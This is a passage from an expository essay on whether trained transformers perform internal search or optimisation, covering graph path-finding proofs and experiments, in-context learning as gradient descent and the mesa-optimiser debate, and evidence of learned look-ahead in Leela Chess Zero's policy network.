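### What more layers add

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single layer is not enough unless it is enormous. They measure a layer's size by multiplying its number of heads, the width of its internal vectors and the number of bits in each entry, which gives the amount of information that the layer can deliver to one position. In a single layer, what the far end of each road contributes to the final position doesn't depend on which road matters for the next move. The layer therefore has to carry information about all the far ends at once. A dense graph with N nodes has on the order of N² roads, so the layer's size must grow in proportion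 to N². With two layers, a size of about N log N is enough. For 1,000 nodes, that is roughly ten thousand instead of a million, leaving aside constant factors. (The saving is in width, and doesn't extend to the number of parameters or the running time.)

Additional layers let the network look ahead before it moves. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can check whether any unvisited neighbour lies on a route that reaches the target within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. If one does, the network moves to that neighbour. Otherwise, it uses ordinary depth-first search.

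| Layers | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps ahead | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 | 129 |

The horizon grows this fast because each extra layer joins paths that earlier layers have already found. If the network has recorded which nodes are within four steps of each node, merging those records once extends the range to eight steps.

In the example, three layers are enough to avoid the detour. C leads from A to E in one more step, so the network outputs A C E. If the target is D, the network moves from A to B instead. A single forward pass selects each move because of where it leads, which is goal-directed computation in the broader sense. The network checks only whether the target is within range, so it may not take the shortest route.

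These are proofs about what a transformer can hold. As with TreeQN, a sceptic can reply that people put the search there.

### Copying a search procedure

Universal approximation guarantees that some network matches any finite list of routes, so what training finds matters more. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn through training to write out paths through trees. A tree is a graph whose branches never rejoin, so only one path connects any two nodes, and Ma and Sojoudi object that such a task hardly involves search.

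Ma and Sojoudi train a network on examples that all use one directed graph, with the node names shuffled. In this graph, a short chain of edges leads to a hub with several dead ends, and the correct trace visits each dead end in turn and comes back. They prove that as training goes on, the probability of an invalid move falls towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, whatever its shape. They also ran the training with 16 nodes and tested the network on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs, which had loops that the training graph lacked. The network learned last to handle situations where an edge also led straight back to the previous node.

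This counts against the idea that a fitted function handles a new input by its resemblance to past examples, since training on one shape of graph was enough for all the others. But the proof relies on major simplifications. Ma and Sojoudi set the first layer by hand, and in the second they trained only the parameters that determine which tokens each head attends to, from carefully chosen starting values. If those values all start out equal, the head for backing up may never begin to work. The training data also consisted of correct search traces, so the network copied a procedure that someone had already written out. Finally, the proof applies to the two-layer network, which ignores the target when it moves, and doesn't establish that training finds the version that looks ahead.

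### A network that works back from the goal

The better evidence for look-ahead comes from a small transformer trained without search traces. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network on 150,000 random trees, each with 16 nodes. The input listed the tree's edges in shuffled order, then a goal, which was one of the tree's end points, and then the root. The network had to output the path from root to goal, beginning with the correct branch. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

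The trained network works backwards from the goal. The first layer joins the two ends of each edge, much as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, and copies the goal into the final position. Each later layer finds the edge that leads into the latest node and adds the node at its other end. Five layers can therefore trace five edges from the goal towards the root in one forward pass.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with a strict form of activation patching. If the attention head in layer 4 only supplies the node three edges above the goal, its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node in that position. They swapped outputs between such trees, layer by layer, and the network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

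On longer paths, the network builds other pieces of path at the same time. It stores them at positions in the input that it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them near the end. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote those positions, the network did just as well on paths of up to four edges but much worse on paths of more than five. The last two layers also raise the scores of neighbours that are not dead ends, a heuristic that helps when the climb does not get far enough.

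For this network, the answer to three of the four questions is clearly yes. It represents nodes that lie ahead on the route, those representations cause its output, and changing the goal in the input changes the path. It doesn't choose among candidates by a score, because there is only one way up from any node in a tree. So it isn't an optimiser in the strict sense, but it does pick a branch because the branch leads to the goal. This refutes the strong version of the curve-fitting claim, at least for a made-up task. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that list the edges from the end points up to the root, and they don't claim that large language models work the same way.

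Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, came closer to search in the strict sense. Their graphs could branch and rejoin, and the network had to output the next node on a path to the goal. They traced which earlier information each step of the computation depended on, and found that the network handles all nodes in parallel. For each node it stores the set of nodes within reach, and each layer merges overlapping sets, so a set can double in size at each layer. Ma and Sojoudi later built this kind of merging by hand, but here the network learned it during training. The network explores many routes at once and keeps the connection that links start to goal, although it scores nodes only by whether they are within reach.

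### Why the same training often fails

Saparov and colleagues' network learned to search only when they chose its training examples carefully. In ordinary random graphs the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on those did badly when the goal was further away. They had to generate graphs in which every distance was equally common and heuristics could not replace search. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but no more.

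Networks failed more completely on a simpler task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The task uses star-shaped graphs, in which several separate paths of equal length lead away from a central node. Given the end of one path, the network must write that path out from the centre. Only the first step is hard, and a person would find it by tracing the path back from the end. The trained networks, including a pretrained GPT-2 and a model that isn't a transformer, instead picked a path at random. With five paths, they were right about a fifth of the time, even on new graphs of exactly the same shape.

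The cause is the usual way of training language models, in which the network predicts each token of the correct answer while seeing all the earlier correct tokens. Once the network sees the first node, it can find each later node by following the edge from the node before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The cheat predicts every token except the first, so the remaining training signal doesn't teach the network to trace a path. To confirm this, they inserted a randomly chosen first node, and the networks followed the path from that node to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

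The networks learned a shortcut even though a short, general solution was available. This failure has more to do with how the data was presented than with fitted functions in general, because the same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path in reverse, and some learned it when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier answer tokens during training. The failure therefore supports the weak version of the curve-fitting claim less than it first appears to.

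Later work has mostly strengthened that reading. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got ordinary next-token training to work on small star graphs by changing minor details. One sufficient change was to sometimes ask for a node partway along a path instead of always the end, so the network could learn to trace short stretches first, then longer ones. None of the fixes kept working as the stars grew. Frydenlund also tested a task with no choice between paths, in which the network had to list the first node of each path with its end. It still failed in 76 of 80 attempts. This suggests that the difficulty is in tracing a path at all and has little to do with planning.

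Changing what the network predicts also helps. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), networks trained to predict several future tokens at once solved the star task, where next-token training failed. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a network that also learned to predict the order of later tokens reached perfect accuracy on stars with five paths of length five. Predicting up to four tokens at once had failed on those graphs.

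Making networks larger is a less promising remedy. Saparov and colleagues found that larger networks were no more reliable at learning to search, and that fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested much bigger models on star graphs, asking only for the first node on the path and allowing no written working. They trained each model on a single path length so that it couldn't build up from easier cases. A tiny transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and OpenAI's vastly larger GPT-4o learned to look five. They couldn't train the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, but it managed seven steps with a few worked examples in its input. They used a lenient test, counting a model as successful if it did detectably better than chance.

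However, not all of those results favour the sceptic. GPT-5.4 could look five steps ahead without any training on the task, so its ordinary training had produced some ability to trace a route through an unfamiliar graph. Models that made no progress when trained on six, seven or eight steps could handle those lengths after training on five. They could carry out the procedure at the longer lengths, but gradient descent couldn't find it by training on those lengths directly, because a network gets no credit for a method that is right in all but one step.

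### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A transformer's layers run one after another, while each layer works on all positions at once. A six-layer network can therefore do only six rounds of sequential work in a forward pass, however wide it is. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) demonstrates this on a small scale with a three-layer transformer, which learned to follow a chain of facts for three steps with perfect accuracy but reached only 46.1% at four steps and 25.1% at five.

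A network can sometimes replace sequential work with parallel work, for example by repeatedly doubling the size of sets of reachable nodes. Ten doublings cover a route of about a thousand steps. The number of layers can therefore grow more slowly than the length of the route, but it does seem to have to grow. Ma and Sojoudi cite results by Clayton Sanford and colleagues in which the number of layers needed to decide whether nodes are connected is about the logarithm of the graph's size.

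Nobody has proved outright that a cleverer method couldn't make do with a fixed number of layers. The usual argument goes through two classes of problems:

- TC0 contains what circuits of fixed depth can solve, if each gate can take a weighted vote among any number of inputs and the circuits stay reasonably small. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, and numbers of modest precision, can only solve problems in TC0.
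- NC1 contains what circuits can solve if each gate has just two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. One such problem is to give the final order of five cups after a long series of swaps.

Finding paths in directed graphs is at least as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most complexity theorists believe, any transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on some large enough graphs.

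As of August 2026, no one had proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Researchers hadn't even ruled out that TC0 circuits, with a separate design for each input length, could solve every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems vastly harder than path-finding. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) rated the field's most important result of the year so far. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the problem had been considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But the result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it doesn't settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ. Ma and Sojoudi's bound for a single layer doesn't assume that they do.

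By Ma and Sojoudi's formula, a 60-layer network could look more than 10¹⁷ steps ahead, given enough width. The limits from complexity theory therefore can't explain why large models stop at five or seven steps. The more likely cause is that training doesn't find a way to look further ahead.

Writing out steps removes the limit that a network's number of layers places on sequential work. Each token the network writes becomes input for another forward pass, so a two-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens has run 2,000 layers in sequence. According to a theorem that Ma and Sojoudi cite, a network can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. Depth-first search suits this process well because each pass needs to find only one move and the text serves as memory. Reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, rely on the same effect.

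Writing the steps down also makes them easier to learn, though training can still be difficult. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path from the goal back to the start, and 20 rounds of parameter updates were enough for 20-step problems. They suggest that models may have to put complex plans into words, where people can read them. Saparov and colleagues trained models to write out a depth-first search on general graphs. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, but training still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger networks didn't fix this.

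## A transformer trained on regression that runs gradient descent

A language model given "cow: calf, dog: puppy, cat:" will usually continue with "kitten". The same model, with the same parameters, will usually continue "cow: milk, hen: eggs, bee:" with "honey". Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for this ability to pick up a task from examples in the input. It fits poorly with Chollet's picture of a trained network as a static database, because the network seems to learn something after training has stopped.

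In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues studied a version of in-context learning in which the right answer is easy to calculate. They trained small transformers on regression, the textbook form of curve fitting. Each input held several pairs (x, y) that followed a linear rule y = wx, plus a test x without its y. Training adjusted the transformer's parameters only to reduce the squared error of its answer for the test x. Because every input had a new w, memorising rules could not help, and training produced a network that itself fits a curve to the pairs in each input.

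### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the test input is 3. An ordinary program could start from w = 0 and run gradient descent on this loss, where N is the number of pairs:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The loss changes with w at a rate of (1/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which at w = 0 is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) / 2 = −5. With a learning rate, or step size, of 0.1, w becomes 0.5, and the prediction for x = 3 becomes 1.5.

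An attention head can do the same calculation. It gives every token a key and a value, and gives the token that is collecting information a query. Multiplying each key by the query produces a score, and the head adds up the values in proportion to their scores:

output = Σ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ × query)

Most transformers first put the scores through softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. The exact equivalence with gradient descent requires linear attention, which omits this step.

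After one gradient step from w = 0 with learning rate η, the prediction for a test input x* is:

w x* = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ × x* = Σ (η/N)yᵢ × (xᵢ × x*)

This is the attention formula, with xᵢ as the key, x* as the query and (η/N)yᵢ as the value. In the example, η/N is 0.05:

| Pair | Key × query | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (2, 4) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 | 1.2 |
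| Sum | | | **1.5** |

The derivation also works when x is a list of numbers. The key and the query are then lists too, and the score is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

The program starts its second gradient step from w = 0.5. Its predictions for the two examples are 0.5 and 1, which are 1.5 and 3 too low. The rate is −(1.5 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 2 = −3.75, and w becomes 0.875. A second attention layer gets the same result without storing w. The first layer works on all tokens at once, so it also computes the predictions 0.5 and 1 for the examples and subtracts them from the stored answers, leaving 1.5 and 3. The second layer applies the same formula to these remainders and gets 0.05 × 1.5 × 3 + 0.05 × 3 × 6 = 1.125. Adding the earlier 1.5 gives 2.625, which is 0.875 × 3. Each further layer would close a quarter of the remaining gap between w and 2.

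The attention sum compares the test input with each example's input and weights that example's answer by how similar the two are, so a sceptic can fairly describe it as matching by resemblance. It is a kernel machine like Domingos's, except that the examples come from the input instead of the training set. As with the route-finder, the same arithmetic is also an algorithm, in this case a step of gradient descent.

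### What training finds

The derivation shows that suitable parameters exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer and compared it with their construction. The two reached the same loss and made the same predictions. Their sensitivities, meaning how each output changes with the test input, also pointed in exactly the same direction. Applying the trained layer repeatedly lowered the loss along the same curve as repeated gradient steps.

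A LessWrong writer called Blaine reviewed this evidence in *gradient descent in activation space a tale of two papers*, an essay that also appeared as *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*. Blaine accepts the one-layer result and considers the sensitivities the best evidence for it, because two different algorithms can easily have the same loss. But Blaine finds the result less surprising than it sounds, because for a given set of examples, a gradient step on a linear model gives an answer that is just a multiple of the test input, and a linear attention layer can hardly compute anything else.

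This point has some merit, but the layer does have to compute the right multiple from examples that weren't in its training data. A theorem in *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* also supports the result. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the proof, a single linear attention layer whose parameters minimise training loss performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent.

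Preconditioning adjusts the step size to the scale of the inputs. In the example, the average of x² is 2.5, so a learning rate of 1/2.5, or 0.4, would reach w = 2 in one step. When x is a list of numbers, some directions may need a larger step than others, and preconditioning adjusts the step in each direction separately.

Deeper networks matched a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues named GD++, rather than plain gradient descent. GD++ also transforms the inputs between steps, which has an effect similar to preconditioning. Blaine suspects that they searched for an algorithm with enough adjustable settings to fit, and asks why GD++ never appears in one-layer networks. A one-layer network has no later layer to benefit from the transformed inputs, which answers the question, but the suspicion is harder to dismiss. For networks with softmax attention, which real language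 models use, the match in sensitivities was close at best.

### From regression to next-token prediction

The 2022 networks were trained to do regression, so it is not very surprising that they learned a regression algorithm. Language models, by contrast, learn only to predict the next token. So in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, where each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest sequences, each list was the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, plus noise. Each sequence had its own random W, so the network had to estimate W from the sequence so far.

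The gradient step needs each x and its y in the same token, but here they arrived in separate tokens. During training, the first layer learned to copy the previous token's contents into each token, in effect building a set of training pairs. A probe could recover the copied contents almost perfectly. To examine the next stage separately, the researchers trained a single linear attention layer on ready-made pairs, and it learned to carry out one gradient step almost exactly.

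In these networks, as in most language models, each token has access only to earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that under this restriction, stacking such layers produces a form of gradient descent that may never settle on the best fit. Von Oswald and colleagues derived a different algorithm, in which the layers gradually precondition the inputs so that a single gradient step comes close to the best fit.

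They found good evidence for this algorithm in ordinary transformers with softmax attention. Over each sequence, the errors of networks with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly as the algorithm's did with three and seven steps, even though the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the networks. Probes also recovered the next item and the preconditioned inputs more accurately from later layers. The result for the next item is weak evidence, because later layers should hold more useful information in any layered network, as discussed under Blaine's essay. The result for the preconditioned inputs is more specific to the proposed algorithm.

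The 2023 work also tested the main alternative, a method close to lookup in which a network could find the most similar earlier items in the sequence and copy what came after them. This method needs softmax to pick out the best matches, and it gets much worse as the lists grow longer, while fitting a line does not. For long enough lists, von Oswald and colleagues could replace the softmax in any one layer after the first with linear attention and lose very little accuracy, so the later layers were not relying on sharp matches.

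The trained networks also make a mistake that suggests they run gradient descent. When given regression problems as a sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, they could solve them without further training, but not as well as possible. The first layer pairs every token with the one before it, so it also treats x₂ as the answer to y₁. An ordinary line-fitting program given the same wrong pairs made similar errors.

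### The dispute over whether this is an optimiser

The 2022 paper started an argument in the comments on a LessWrong summary, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. The researcher David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". His description fits the usage of Hubinger and colleagues, who count gradient descent as an optimiser, because the trained network runs gradient descent in its forward pass on an objective defined by the examples in its input.

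The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist replied that it is "vacuous" to call something an optimiser if it cannot adapt to a change of objective. Like Hubinger and colleagues' brick, any program maximises some function. A general gradient descent program takes a loss function, differentiates it and follows the result. The transformer contains only the formula for the derivative of squared error. If the objective were average absolute error instead, the first step in the example would take w to 0.15, because only the sign of each error would matter. The network has no setting that one could change to get this step, and a linear attention layer can't compute a sign.

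This test may be too strict, though. The route-finder in the four-town example counted as retargetable because it could minimise tolls instead of kilometres, but in both cases it adds up a number for each road. It would need new code to find the route whose longest road is as short as possible. The regression network passes a comparable test, since it fits a different line when someone replaces the answers 2 and 4 with 5 and 10. A standard that excludes the network because the form of its loss is fixed would also exclude many ordinary planning programs.

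The better objection is that a one-layer network doesn't represent an objective. It never calculates the loss, compares candidate values of w or stores the value it has implicitly reached. The attention sum also doesn't determine which loss the network is reducing. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied networks that sort points into classes. Their loss was cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right class a low probability. They showed that one gradient step on this loss, starting from zero, gives the same sum of answers weighted by similarity, which the network then converts into probabilities. The same layer can therefore be said to descend two different losses.

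From the second step onwards, the two losses require different residuals, so saying that a deeper network reduces squared error is more meaningful. In the two-layer construction, the network records how far its current fit is from each example and uses those errors to improve the fit. This makes it much closer to an optimiser, although it still follows one path instead of comparing candidates. The trained networks are harder to classify because the algorithm that best describes them uses most of its layers for preconditioning.

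Other commenters made the separate point that no part of the network computes how its answer would affect the world. Even if the network is an optimiser, it optimises only how well an internal line fits some examples, so it is poor evidence about systems that pursue outcomes. It is still evidence against a common argument for the weak version of the curve-fitting claim, which is that an internal optimisation procedure is too contrived for training to find.

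### When training finds a gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, worked out when training finds this procedure. They analysed one linear attention layer that learns to predict the next item in sequences much like those of 2023, but without noise and with a simpler W. The entries in each item are complex numbers, which W rotates without changing their size. They proved that training leads to exactly one gradient step from zero if the first item in each sequence meets a condition. The condition holds, for example, if that item's entries are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The proof also assumes a convenient choice of starting parameters, but in simulations, models with more ordinary starting parameters performed equally well on new sequences.

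Even then, the network may predict badly. With bell-curve data, its prediction is on average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. This happens because the right step size for an entry of size x is 1/x², but the network has to use one step size for every sequence. Large entries produce the largest squared errors, so training favours a small step. The best compromise is the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶, which for a standard bell curve is 3/15, or 1/5. The network does learn to predict correctly if each sequence starts with a single non-zero entry that always has the same size.

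The result generally fails without the condition. Zheng and colleagues proved that when every sequence starts with the same list of ones, the trained layer doesn't perform a plain gradient step. In their simulations, its step was closer to a preconditioned one. They suggest that deeper networks could overcome the prediction problem, but their theory covers only one layer.

### Other ways to learn from the input

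A network may learn gradient descent, a related algorithm or something quite different, depending on the task. Dragutinović and colleagues trained softmax networks to classify points. These networks used a similarity that falls off with distance, and took smaller steps when many examples lay near the test point. This is still mathematically a gradient step, but it is closer to copying from the nearest examples.

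*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses sequences in which each token depends on one of several earlier positions. How often each position is used varies between sequences, so the network has to estimate these proportions as it reads. Mirror descent updates the estimates by multiplying each one by a positive factor based on the gradient, then rescaling them to add up to 1. Unlike adding or subtracting, this can't make a proportion negative. D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer transformer that performs one such step exactly. Networks they trained from scratch closely matched its predictions and attention patterns, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

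In-context learning can also work by lookup. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each next symbol depended only on the current one. They varied the number of different probability tables that generated the sequences. With few tables, the network memorised them all, identified the current table from the input and retrieved its probabilities. This method failed on sequences from new tables. With many tables, the network instead based its predictions on what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, which also worked for new tables. For some numbers in between, it first learned this general method and later switched to memorising.

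Gibson and colleagues traced the two methods to different circuits. The memorising network is close to Chollet's static database, but someone who tested it only on familiar tables would see it adapt to its input much as the other network does.

### Do language models do this?

The evidence for full-scale language models is much weaker. Damai Dai and colleagues had claimed that in-context learning in models such as GPT is implicitly a form of further training. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested this on LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They compared putting examples in the model's input with training it on the same examples by gradient descent, and found that the two changed its outputs differently. The order of the examples is one source of the difference. Ordinary gradient descent averages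 over all examples, so their order doesn't matter, but rearranging eight examples in the input changed the model's answers to a news-classification task.

Shen and colleagues also argue that the 2022 construction doesn't look like a real model, because its key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at LLaMa's size, and the actual matrices are far less sparse. This argument is weaker than it looks, because rotating the internal coordinates of a linear attention layer can fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. A bigger problem is that the construction divides by the number of examples, with no account of how a model would obtain that number.

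These tests are strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' claim, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a language model fits some small internal model to its input, because retraining LLaMa's own parameters would not reveal such a model. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

The first-layer mechanism that attaches each token to its predecessor suggests a link to real models. Researchers had already found it in transformers trained on natural language, where it appears at about the time in-context learning improves. But a network that copies whatever followed the last occurrence of a word needs the same mechanism, so finding it doesn't show which method the later layers use.

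Blaine also doubts that the regression task resembles what language models do. In regression, the examples contain all the information the network needs. When a prompt lists two countries with their capitals and then Germany, a language model that answers "Berlin" is using a fact it learned in training, and it needs the examples only to identify the question.

A more general equivalence applies to real language models, but it is much less informative. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer layer as a small change to the layer's parameters. As the prompt grows token by token, these changes form a sequence that can be written as gradient descent. This holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form is automatic, so nostalgebraist's complaint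 applies here too. For example, if a parameter moves from 0 to 0.5 for any reason, that move is a gradient step on the loss −5w with a learning rate of 0.1.

The complaint does not apply to the regression result because the loss there is the squared error on the examples, which the researchers specified before looking at the network. Dherin and colleagues derive the same loss from their formula, but only for linear attention with specially chosen parameters.

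## A chess network that looks ahead without a search program

Researchers built the path-finding and regression networks to study them, using tasks that one short algorithm can solve. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess program built to win games. It normally uses ordinary code to search through possible continuations and a neural network to evaluate them, but the network can also play without the search. Leela's policy network takes a chess position and, in one forward pass, outputs a probability for every legal move. A program that played only the policy network's choices reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs and below the best professionals.

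Strong human players and conventional chess programs choose moves partly by working out what would happen after each one. A network might instead rely on heuristics, such as a preference for knight moves that attack two pieces at once. Leela is a useful test of the weak version of the curve-fitting claim because nobody designed the network to demonstrate look-ahead. However, chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, and the way Leela's developers trained it may favour look-ahead too.

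### Learning to output what a search would return

The policy network learns from the search program, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The full program plays against itself, and in each position the search visits some moves more often than others. Training adjusts the policy network until its probabilities match each move's share of the visits. If 800 of 1,000 visits went to a knight move, the network should give that move a probability of 80%.

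This approach is known as amortised planning. The computationally intensive searches happen once, before or during training, and the network then outputs in a single step roughly what a search would have returned. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested the limits of this approach in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each of the 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, a short program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

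In fast games against people, this transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, possibly because they punish its occasional blunders more severely. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, though only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. Stockfish solved 99.8% of the same puzzles.

The transformer could be imitating Stockfish's search with anything from a huge stock of heuristics to a short look-ahead along a few promising lines. It can't be using a lookup table, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that are new to it. It can hardly be repeating Stockfish's search either, because it has only 16 layers, while Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, estimates that Stockfish examines about 250,000 positions in 0.05 seconds.

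Goldberg, a computer scientist, is sceptical. He points out that the transformer plays without search but was trained on labels that took a great deal of search to produce, and he thinks it has learned to match positions to strong moves without representing plans. His best example is how it plays positions that are already won. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the labels did not favour a mate in three over a mate in five. The transformer could start on one winning plan, switch to another at the next move and never finish. To prevent this, they had Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all looked winning.

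That flaw comes from the labels. A perfect search program that reported only "winning" for each move would dither in the same way, so the example reveals little about what happens inside the transformer. Another of Ruoss and colleagues' experiments, which varied the number of layers but not the number of parameters, also reveals little. Networks with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with eight, 16 and 32 all solved about 80%. Extra layers would help a network work out moves one after another, but they would also help a network build better heuristics.

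### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Leela's policy network. They define look-ahead as representing particular moves the network is likely to play later and using them to choose its present move. They count each player's turn as one move, so in a puzzle the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second.

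They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line of at least three moves. Many of these are easy to solve by heuristics, so they applied three filters:

- They discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network gave more than 10% to any of the solver's moves. This network has 390,000 parameters, while Leela's has 109 million.
- They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave every one of the solver's moves at least 50%. If Leela failed a puzzle, they wouldn't know which future line to look for.
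- They kept only puzzles in which even the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. Otherwise the third move would depend on which reply the opponent chose.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The filters make look-ahead much easier to find, but they also limit the results to 2.5% of a collection that already leaves out ordinary positions.

In one of the puzzles, Black's king is in the corner, on h8, with a pawn in front of it on h7. (Letters number the columns of the board from a to h, and digits number the rows from 1 to 8.) White has a rook on d4 and can win only by giving up a knight:

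| Move | Player | What happens | Target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | The knight moves to g6 and gives check | g6 |
| 2 | Black | The h7 pawn captures the knight | g6 |
| 3 | White | The rook moves from d4 to h4, with checkmate | h4 |

The pawn's capture is Black's only legal reply, and it opens the column between h4 and the king. Someone who counted only the pieces would reject the first move because it loses a knight for nothing. The move's value depends on what a rook could do on h4 two moves later.

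### Tracing the third move

Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own internal state at every layer. This let Jenner and colleagues apply activation patching to one square at a time.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, that sharply lowered Leela's rating of the winning move but barely affected the weak network's rating. In the example, the change was on h6, which lies on the rook's path from h4 to the king. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its internal state for one square at one layer with the corresponding state from the altered board.

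In the example, h6 mattered most in Leela's early layers because it was the only square that differed between the two boards. In the last layers, g6 mattered most because Leela computes a move's final score from the squares where the move starts and ends. In the layers between, the most important square was h4, an empty square where White cannot usefully play yet.

The pattern held across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the winning move's probability and the combined probability of all other moves. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also found the most damaging square to patch in each puzzle among the 61 others, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. Patching that square lowered the log-odds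 by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to only 37%. This comparison is demanding because they had named the third move's target in advance and compared it with the most damaging of 61 squares.

Information about h4 can affect the choice of a knight move to g6 only if something carries it there. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that often does this, copying information from the third move's target square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of squares, that determine how much information passes between them. Setting only the number for this connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or below. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together lowered the log-odds much less.

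Jenner and colleagues also tested whether the network computes what the third move would achieve. Many of Leela's attention heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, including 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, a rook head could carry information that a rook on h4 would attack the king. For puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked the information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would stand there. They left open the connection to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move itself. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

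Finally, they trained a probe to identify the third move's target square from Leela's internal state. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself.

Leela therefore seems to represent the future move and use it, but the evidence varies across puzzles. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, as in the example. In the remaining puzzles, most effects were weaker, and the connection in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined. Jenner told Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* that some puzzles showed no effect. He suspects that the network always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics often determine the move without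 it.

### Patterns that span several moves

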